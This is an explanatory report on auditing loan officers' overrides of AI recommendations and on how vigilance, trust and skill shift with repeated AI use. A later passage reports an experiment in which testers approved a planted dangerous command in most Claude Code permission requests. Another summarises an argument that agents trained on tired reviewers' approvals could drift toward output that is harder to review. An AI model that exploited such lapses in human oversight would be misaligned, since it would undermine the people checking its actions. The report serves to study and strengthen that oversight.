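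Sampling more heavily where errors are likely finds more of them for the same work. Suppose 240 of A's acceptances had a confidence score below 70% and contained 30 of the 50 errors. The other 700 contained 20. Auditing 60 of the low-confidence cases and 40 of the others should find about nine errors instead of five. To estimate the total, the bank counts each error found in the first group as 4 (240/60) and each in the second as 17.5 (700/40). It should never skip the high-confidence cases, because officers have the least reason to suspect errors there.

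The bank can use the same method to sample more of the largest loans or the fastest acceptances. Software should draw the sample after officers have made their decisions, so that they can't prepare for the review and managers can't choose which cases are in it. The bank can also measure the catch rate with planted test cases, which a later section covers.

### Judging the cases

An auditor who knows that a respected colleague approved a loan, or that the AI recommended it, may go along with the decision. The bank can reduce this risk by revealing the information in stages:

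1. The auditor reads the file as it stood at the time, including notes of any telephone calls, and records a decision. The recommendation, score, final decision and officer's name stay hidden.
2. The auditor sees the AI's recommendation and the officer's decision and reason, still without the name, and notes whether any evidence there changes their mind.
3. The bank compares both judgements with the outcome, if it has one.

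Auditors should review overrides and acceptances in one queue, because if they know that a file is an override, they know that the officer and the AI disagreed. Hiding names won't always work in a small office where people recognise one another's notes, so a small bank may need an auditor from another branch.

The auditor assesses whether a decision was sound, which can't be determined from its outcome alone. A borrower with a 95% chance of repaying may still default, and that doesn't make the approval a bad decision.

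#### Double marking

Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose an auditor misjudges 5% of files and reviews 100 acceptances, of which 5 are wrong. On average, the auditor will flag about 4.75 of the 5 wrong ones and about 4.75 of the 95 right ones, so about half of the acceptances flagged as wrong will be right.

A second auditor should therefore judge every flagged file independently, with unflagged files mixed in so that the auditor can't easily tell which were flagged. If the second auditor is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the two will flag about five files in common, nearly all of them real errors. A third person should settle disagreements.

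The raw rate of agreement between auditors is misleading. Two auditors who each flagged a random 5% of files would agree on 90.5% of them, because both would pass most files. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the auditors agree on 95% of files and would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. That is less than half of the possible improvement over chance, so the bank should clarify its standards before it judges officers by them.

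US bank supervisors expect similar independence from the people who check scoring models. The FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, covers scoring in a 2007 chapter of its credit-card manual. Under that chapter, a bank can use an auditor, a consultant or its own staff, provided the review is as independent as practicable. The FDIC also warns examiners that a gap between a model's prediction and an alternative one doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Likewise, an auditor's disagreement with an officer doesn't necessarily mean the officer was wrong.

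### How often to review

The more applications an officer handles, the sooner a review can measure that officer's rates. An officer who handles 60 applications a day reaches 1,000 in about 17 working days, so a monthly review would cover about 60 overrides at A's override rate. At the same rate, an officer who handles 1,000 applications a year makes only about 15 overrides a quarter. Auditors can still learn from those 15 files, but the bank should calculate that officer's rates no more than once a year, or calculate rates only for the team.

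How often the bank needs to review overrides depends on how much money it would lose while a fault goes undetected. Suppose a new fault leads to two extra defaults a week, each costing $9,000. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time and the next review always finds it, it will run for an average of 6.5 weeks with quarterly reviews and about 2.2 weeks with monthly ones. Monthly reviews would therefore save about $78,000 per fault, which the bank can weigh against the cost of eight more reviews a year.

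BankersOnline, a trade publication, reports that the OCC suggests analysing the results of a credit-scoring system at least once a year. That is a sensible minimum, but a bank should also review overrides soon after any change to the model, the screen or its lending policy. Between reviews, software can monitor the override rate and alert someone to a sudden change.

### What the patterns suggest

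When many officers override the same kind of recommendation, the likely cause is a fault in the model or a conflict with policy. Suppose self-employed applicants make up 10% of applications but a third of a month's overrides (40 of 120). The software may be treating their quarterly income as annual income, or the bank may have a rule about business accounts that the model leaves out. Developers should correct the software if the auditors agree with most of these overrides. If the auditors disagree with most of them, the officers may share a misconception, and changing the software to match their decisions would make it worse.

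Overrides are harder to interpret when one officer makes most of them. The officer may handle the hardest files, spot errors that colleagues miss, or simply distrust the system. Auditors should compare the officer's precision with that of colleagues who have similar cases, allowing for the small numbers. They should also look at officers who rarely override. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, which makes the clinician's agreement almost worthless as evidence. Reviewer A accepts 94% and still catches 30 errors, so the acceptance rate alone can't identify people who accept recommendations without evaluating them.

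A fall in overrides after a model update may be good or bad news. Suppose A's overrides drop from 60 to 30 per 1,000, and 15 of the 30 are correct.

| | The model improved | A became less careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 37.5% | about 19% |
| Errors among 970 acceptances | 25 (2.6%) | 65 (6.7%) |

The override log is identical in both cases, but the sample of acceptances can distinguish them. A sample of 100 from A alone would contain about three errors in one case and seven in the other, too small a difference to be conclusive. In a sample of 1,000 from a team with the same pattern, the bank would expect about 26 or 67. Before the update, the bank can also run the new version in the background and compare its recommendations with the old version's on the same applications. Shahid and colleagues include such a "shadow"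 mode in their protocol.

### High-side and low-side overrides

Banks' experience with credit scores shows why overrides in each direction need separate records. In the earlier example, A made 60 overrides, approving 35 applicants the AI would decline (low-side) and refusing 25 it would approve (high-side). If the AI had recommended declining 300 of the 1,000 applicants and approving the other 700, A's low-side rate would be 35/300, or about 12%, and the high-side rate would be 25/700, or about 4%.

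The bank can follow the low-side loans. Of A's 35, 14 defaulted, or 40%. If the score predicts that 55% of such applicants will default, A has picked better risks than the score alone would. But at the costs used earlier, lending pays only when fewer than 10% default, so A's choices still lose money. The bank needs both comparisons because the first measures A's skill at choosing among low-scoring applicants and the second shows whether the bank should lend to them at all.

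High-side overrides, in which a bank rejects applicants whose scores qualify them for credit, leave no repayment record. The FDIC describes a common substitute called reject inference, in which a bank assumes how rejected applicants would have performed. Banks use it because lending to people they would otherwise reject, in order to improve a model, could be very expensive. The inferred outcomes will be wrong if the assumptions are, so auditors should also examine the files and reasons behind high-side overrides. They should compare high-side and low-side override rates between groups of applicants, because discretionary decisions can hide discrimination.

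Low-side overrides can also make a scoring system look worse than it is. The FDIC suggests testing such a system by checking that delinquency rises as scores worsen. If officers approve only the most promising low scorers, delinquency in the low bands will be lower than it would be among all low scorers. The bank should therefore mark overrides in the data it uses to test the system.

OCC (1997), a bulletin on credit scoring, told banks to review reports on how overrides perform and listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had seen. The regulator's news release warned that excessive overrides can undermine a model's integrity. An undated BankersOnline answer to a reader discusses a rumour that examiners looked for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. It notes that the figure wasn't in the written examination procedures and advises lenders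 not to rely on it. A fixed limit would be a poor guide anyway. A's overall override rate of 6% is below 10%, but A's low-side rate is above it, and neither rate shows that A's overrides add nothing to accuracy.

BankersOnline also recommends tracking overrides by department and loan officer, which helps to locate a problem.

### Acting on the results

Officers should get specific cases back in private, within weeks if possible. A file with the overlooked payslip marked is more useful to them than a notice that their catch rate is 39%. They should see their good overrides as well as their mistakes, and be able to dispute the audit, because they may know something that isn't in the file.

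Developers need the clusters of overrides, with the inputs, model version and auditors' judgements. Where the model and the lending policy conflict, a manager has to decide which to change. Each finding needs a deadline and someone named as responsible for it, and the next review should include extra cases of the same kind to check whether the fix worked.

#### Override targets

A target for the number of overrides encourages officers to override whether or not it is justified. Reviewer B made 30 overrides, of which 24 were right and 6 were wrong, for a net gain of 18 correct decisions. Suppose a manager who is worried about rubber-stamping demands 50. If B picks the other 20 at random from the accepted cases, about 1 will correct an error and 19 will reverse a correct recommendation. B's net gain then falls to about zero, even though B looks more active in the report.

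An officer who is close to an upper limit on overrides can avoid logging another one by changing the applicant's stated income and rerunning the software until it produces the decision the officer wants. The log should therefore keep every run and every changed input. Officers can also game a precision target by overriding only the most obvious errors.

#### Learning from overrides

Developers may want to retrain the model on officers' decisions. Retraining on Reviewer A's decisions would achieve nothing on average, because A's overrides added as many errors as they removed, so A's decisions are no more accurate as labels than the model's own recommendations.

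Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to people who are better at the task. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the AI's recommendation is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much better the alternative really is and β increases with the clinician's skill. If d is 1, a clinician with a β of 2 prefers the better option 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. An override by the first is therefore much stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

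Reviewers' skill is hard to measure. A system that rates reviewers only by how often they agree with one another could score an expert who disagrees with the rest as a poor reviewer. Singh and colleagues plan to use patients' later outcomes, but a bank has no such outcomes for the applicants it refuses. The bank could more safely retrain its model only on cases with a known outcome or a confirmed audit judgement, and test the new model on audited cases left out of training. This leaves fewer training examples, and they still under-represent refused applicants who would have repaid.

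### Does regular review improve later decisions?

There is very little direct evidence that regularly reviewing overrides keeps them sound. The OCC's advice draws on faults that examiners saw in banks, and its bulletin doesn't compare banks that reviewed their overrides with banks that didn't. Singh and colleagues developed their framework while trying to improve clinicians' work, but its predictions are still being tested.

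The indirect evidence is mixed. In a study of bail judges, earlier results partly predicted later ones, so a review can identify lasting differences between people, but the study didn't try to improve the judges. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned to interpret an AI's confidence within 50 rounds, but they saw the right answer after every round. An officer whose bank audits 160 of 1,000 decisions gets far less feedback, and it arrives weeks late. The case for using reviews to find faults in software and policy is stronger, because one correction then applies to every later application.

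A bank can test how audit results affect its officers by sending the results to a random half of them this quarter and to the rest next quarter, while auditing both halves the same way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 37.5% to 50%, it needs about 240 wrong recommendations in each half. If 8% of recommendations are wrong, that means auditing about 3,000 files per half, and more if officers differ widely.

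## How attention and skill change with repeated use

An audit in March shows how well officers reviewed recommendations before March. By September, the same officers may catch more or fewer errors, even if the software and the applicants haven't changed. At least five processes can cause this, and each has a typical effect on how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations.

| Process | What happens | Acceptance when the AI is right | Acceptance when the AI is wrong |
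| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling vigilance | Attention fades over a long stretch in which little goes wrong | Rises | Rises |
| Learned trust | After a run of correct outputs, officers expect the next one to be correct | Rises | Rises |
| Alert fatigue | Officers dismiss warnings because there are too many, or too many false ones | Falls | Falls |
| Learning the system's strengths | Officers find out which recommendations deserve trust | Rises | Falls |
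| Loss of unaided skill | Officers get worse at judging a case themselves | Little change | Rises |

The first two processes look the same in the table, but a rest should restore vigilance and leave learned trust unchanged. Loss of skill is easiest to see when officers have to work without the AI.

### Four effects of repeated exposure

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi) defines four effects describing how the value of an AI's help changes with use. Suppose the bank randomly divides its officers into four groups in January and compares their accuracy on similar applications in December.

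| January to November | December | Accuracy in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | Without AI | 82% |
| Without AI | With AI | 90% |
| With AI | With AI | 87% |
| With AI | Without AI | 78% |

- The immediate effect is what officers gain when they see the AI for the first time: 90 − 82, or +8 points.
- The habituation effect is the difference between officers who have had the AI all year and officers who have just received it: 87 − 90, or −3 points.
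- The global effect is the difference between having the AI all year and never having it: 87 − 82, or +5 points. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is the difference between officers who have just lost the AI and officers who never had it: 78 − 82, or −4 points. A negative figure indicates deskilling.

A bank that measured only the global effect would see a gain of five points. It wouldn't know that the gain had once been eight, or that its officers would now do worse in an outage than if they had never used the software.

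Officers can also do worse at first and improve with practice, in which case an early test could persuade the bank to abandon a useful system. The bank can't identify the cause of the change from the habituation effect alone. Officers could lose three points by trusting the AI too much or by ignoring it, so the bank also needs the acceptance rates in the first table. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people as well.

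Comparing the same officers in January and December is a poor substitute for comparing the four groups. Over a year, officers gain experience, the mix of applicants shifts and the workload changes. The four groups are compared in the same month, so these changes affect them equally.

#### Why a short trial can mislead

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 (19%) dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with exposure.

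One of their models of growing automation bias shows what the other trials could miss. Each officer has a level of exposure between 0 and 1, which is a running average of how often they have seen the AI's advice:

new exposure = 0.99 × old exposure + 0.01 × (1 if the officer saw the advice, 0 if not)

The 0.99 is invented. Suppose also that an officer's agreement with the AI rises by 10 percentage points as exposure goes from 0 to 1. An officer who sees the advice in every case reaches an exposure of 0.63 after 100 cases, and their average exposure over those cases is 0.37. A trial of 100 cases per officer would therefore show an average rise of 3.7 points, although the eventual rise is 10 points.

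If each officer sees the advice in a random half of cases, exposure levels off at about 0.5, so even a longer trial would never show much more than half of the rise. The bail trial in Dane County used this design with one judge. Its researchers looked for signs that earlier cases affected later decisions and found none, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) suggests that a judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them to stay consistent.

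Wang and Baiocchi solve this by randomising people to different dates for starting and stopping. With 12 monthly steps, there are 24 possible schedules, which is too many for most banks. The four groups above are enough if the bank only wants to know about December. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point skilling effect, the bank would need about 1,570 decisions with known right answers in each of the two groups it compares, and more if officers differ widely.

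### Attention during a session

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments from 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge adds that making people write a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

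The half-hour limit may not apply to loan officers, who must decide on every file. People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one are a closer comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle these requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

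The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them in an announcement that Claude Code would stop asking for most of these approvals by default, and poor human review supports that decision. The setting was also artificial. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. That could explain why so few rejected the command, but it doesn't obviously explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

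Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall is a difference between testers who saw it early and testers who saw it late. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more requests, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. If the groups were similar, the cause could be tiredness, habit or the trust that builds up over 50 harmless requests, and the experiment can't separate these.

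In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like a low override rate at the bank, this is ambiguous, because most of the commands are probably safe. But when Claude Code presents plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does show that users are willing to say no when a request is substantial enough to think about. Many no longer review the smaller requests at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the permission checks switched off.

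### Trust after a run of correct outputs

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the AI made ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that moderately experienced radiologists graded 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Their results were much closer to those of the inexperienced group than to those of the very experienced group. When the AI suggested too high a grade, the average bias was 4 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their grades.

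Every radiologist in the experiment saw the same kind of opening run, and no group saw errors from the start. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the deference came from those ten suggestions, though it is often cited as evidence that early success breeds trust.

If ten correct outputs in a row do make an officer trust an AI more, they should do so only slightly. An AI that is right 92% of the time produces ten correct outputs in a row 43% of the time, and even one that is right only 75% of the time does so about 6% of the time. The officer would need a far longer record to tell the two systems apart.

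Experience can also teach people when to trust a system, as it did in Li and Steyvers's experiment, but only if people find out when the system was wrong. An officer who accepts everything never sees the system fail, so each unnoticed error adds to their trust.

### When people stop responding

People can also respond less to a system over time. Raji and Liu model two ways in which a judge might stop responding to a risk score. In one, the judge has a limited capacity to act on "high risk" results and responds less as they become more common. In the other, the judge sees the score turn out wrong and trusts it less. These are mathematical models, not observations of judges, but Raji and Liu also cite a study of sepsis warnings in which a few bad predictions were enough to cause alert fatigue.

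The first kind of fatigue can occur even if every alert is correct. Suppose fraud software correctly flags 40 customers a day, but an officer has time to investigate only 15. The officer has to set aside the other 25 and may get used to doing so. More accurate software wouldn't help. The second kind comes from false alarms, such as the many needless drug warnings that clinicians dismiss.

Tired or distracted people tend to choose whichever response takes the least effort. That is usually approval for a permission request and dismissal for a drug warning. The same lapse of attention can therefore look like too much trust in one system and too little in another.

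A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges' bail-setting changed substantially at first, although the number of people they released rose only slightly. Over time, the judges returned to their earlier habits. A study that ended after a few months would have overestimated the law's lasting effect.

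The judges may have lost trust in the tool, found that it left out things they cared about, or gone back to what they knew. Returning to old habits wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some judges may have had better information than the tool. Either way, Kentucky shows that people don't always become more deferential with use. A bank that watches only for rubber-stamping could miss officers who have stopped looking at the recommendation.

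### Why people miss rare errors

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. Boredom partly explains such misses, but even a fully attentive reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

Signal detection theory explains why. If errors are common, moderately suspicious evidence often indicates a real error. If they are rare, the same evidence is usually a false alarm, so the officer should demand more of it. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best threshold for an override is

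threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e) / d′

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and d′ is the officer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The threshold is in standard deviations above the average evidence for a right recommendation. The table applies the formula to an officer with a d′ of 2.0, about the same as Reviewer B.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Best catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
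| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 62% | 124 | 76 |
| 80 | 41% | 33 | 47 |
| 20 | 17% | 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 5 |

The officer is equally skilled and attentive in every row, so a low catch rate on a very accurate system is weak evidence of carelessness. But if missing an error costs nine times as much as a wrong override, the best catch rate at 20 errors per 1,000 is 56% instead of 17%. An officer who doesn't adjust for the difference in cost will let through many errors that the bank would have paid to catch.

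A high threshold also becomes a problem if the system suddenly gets worse, because the bank needs the officer most when the officer's expectations are out of date. Suppose an officer has adjusted to 20 errors per 1,000 and a faulty update raises the number to 200. With the old threshold, the officer would catch about 34 of the 200 errors, compared with 124 after adjusting.

Careful reading also finds less when errors are rare. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and finds 60% of errors. With 80 errors per 1,000 files, officers spend about an hour and three-quarters for each error they find. With 20 per 1,000, they spend nearly seven hours. A busy officer may reasonably start to skim, which lowers both d′ and the number of overrides. If the system makes only five errors per 1,000 files, an officer who reviews 1,000 files a year will encounter about five errors, too few to learn what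 they look like.

### Does unaided skill decline?

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the days without AI with those from the three months before it was introduced.

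The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main objection is that other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or a tighter schedule could have lowered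 detection. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, because they didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

Chance may also explain part of the decline. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that this was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

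Detection may also have fallen on days when the doctors used AI, which a loss of unaided skill alone would not explain. They found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on those days, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the drop was real, either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or something unrelated to the AI had lowered detection on all days.

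Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the image because the AI usually covers them can resume immediately, but one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which might have helped to distinguish changed habits from lost skill.

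#### Later studies

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

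| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was turned off than before it was turned on. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss slightly smaller than the six-point drop in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the group was still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

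Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura and colleagues studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023 (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). Detection in examinations without AI did not decline over that period. In those examinations, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It was not a randomised trial, and three years of ordinary practice could have offset some deskilling.

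None of these studies measured the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because none compared doctors who had used AI with a random group who never had. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. Given the two later studies, the case for a large and lasting loss of skill looks weak, at least for doctors who keep practising.

That condition may not hold at a bank. The doctors in all three studies still performed every examination themselves, and most regularly did so without AI. An officer who sees a recommendation on every file for five years gets no unaided practice, so the colonoscopy results offer only limited reassurance.

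### Why a more reliable system can leave a less able reviewer

Bainbridge's paper is about factories and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Most of the steps in its argument also apply to reviewers of AI.

Skills decline without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop it only by applying it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone is a poor replacement for practice. People who no longer control a process themselves also lose track of its current state. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has no such preparation, yet they usually have to take over because conditions are abnormal, when they need more skill than usual.

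Checking the computer's individual decisions is no easier. Bainbridge asks how a person can know which decisions to accept if the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than people do. Loan officers can partly judge a decision when they know something that isn't in the file, but otherwise checking is much harder.

More reliable systems make these problems worse because they give people fewer occasions to step in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The problems can also take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would lack. Similarly, a bank that automates today still has officers who decided thousands of loans themselves, but in ten years it may have reviewers who have never decided one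 without a recommendation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can produce plans, actions and text faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to approve steps while trying to do their own work. They cite research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

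Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that Bainbridge's factories didn't have. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which is harder to review properly. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but they don't show that it has happened.

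Mitchell and colleagues make two arguments against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. First, a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they must authorise while it works. Second, agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument identifies a real difference. But their evidence that AI use is already damaging people's abilities includes personal accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well someone reviews an agent's work months later.

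Decisions can improve even as the reviewer becomes less able to catch errors. In the table of rare errors, the officer's catch rate falls from 62% to 5% as the system improves, but the number of errors that get through also falls, from 76 to 5. If the bank could rely on the system staying that good, it would have little reason to worry about its officers' skills. Bainbridge's argument matters most when the bank can't rely on that, because a faulty update or an unfamiliar kind of applicant could bring back the errors after the officers have lost the ability to spot them.

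## Keeping reviewers attentive

Asking people to concentrate is easy but probably does little. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that hospitals can't depend on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe, and suggest designing the work to help clinicians stay watchful. Training alone has also done poorly. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 20 hours of it didn't protect physicians from planted errors. The remedies below change the work itself, and the evidence for them ranges from large airport datasets to almost nothing.

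### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In an independent first judgement, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then keeps or changes that decision. An officer who sees "decline" first may read the file looking for reasons to decline, while one who has already written "approve, steady income" at least notices the disagreement. Researchers call this and similar methods cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept an answer.

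Early support came from an online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it picked the wrong one, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation followed it 64% of the time. People whose screen forced them to think first, for example by delaying the suggestion, followed it 48% of the time. They chose the right ingredient on 27% of these questions, compared with 8% for the explanation group. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing people to think first closed less than half of the gap between the explanation group and those working without AI.

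Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with the reviewers who may most need help, those who scored low on "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking).

#### The heart-sound trial

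The experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, also tested whether deciding first helps people cope with a failing system. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 physicians with more experience. Each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

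Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before the recording. The other half listened, gave a classification and a confidence rating, and only then saw the recommendation. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding first didn't help overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that decided first got 52% right and the other group 65%. Participants had only two options, so these figures are also the groups' catch rates.

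Based on the reported spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly −2 to 27 points, so the gap could be due to chance. However, the pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups. The trial is therefore weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it suggests that a large benefit is unlikely when a system fails this badly.

Without being prompted, 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 33% of those who decided first and 42% of the others said it had become less reliable.

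People seem to have given up correct first answers because they treated disagreements with the AI as evidence against themselves. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same in all four blocks, but their confidence in it fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Treating disagreements this way was sensible at first, given what they knew. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI alone is right in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%, so when they disagree, the AI is right six times out of seven.

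The number of disagreements should have revealed the AI's errors. On those figures, the doctor and the AI would disagree on about two recordings in ten. With an AI that is always wrong, they would disagree on eight in ten. Few people keep such a tally while they work, but software can. If a bank records its officers' first judgements, its software can raise an alarm when the rate of disagreement jumps, even if no officer has noticed.

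In practice, this may be a better reason to collect first judgements than their effect on individual decisions.

Schlicker and colleagues point out that their participants worked in a lab, with no patient in the room and no other clinical information. The AI's decline was fast and always followed the same order, whereas real faults may be subtler or come and go. The researchers also can't tell how much of the last block's result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched pictures. They suggest that forming a view on every case may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time, but they didn't measure this benefit.

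#### What deciding first costs

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders when the AI was working well. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who committed to their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

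Deciding first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted 10 to 12 minutes, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was about a minute and a half, which could not easily be due to chance.

The physicians who decided before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it, and the researchers saw signs that its analysis, which was meant to be independent, drew on those answers. A bank should store first judgements where the model can't read them. Otherwise, the model may repeat an officer's mistake and seem to confirm it.

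An officer in a hurry can also type "approve" without opening the file. An officer whose first answers are no more accurate than approving everyone isn't judging the cases. The evidence that deciding first improves accuracy is weak, so a bank has better grounds for requiring it in a random tenth of cases than in all of them. That is enough to monitor disagreement and give officers some practice.

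### Prompts and nudges

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried changing what physicians see beside an AI's recommendation. In their randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

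The control group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Qazi and colleagues report that the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons.

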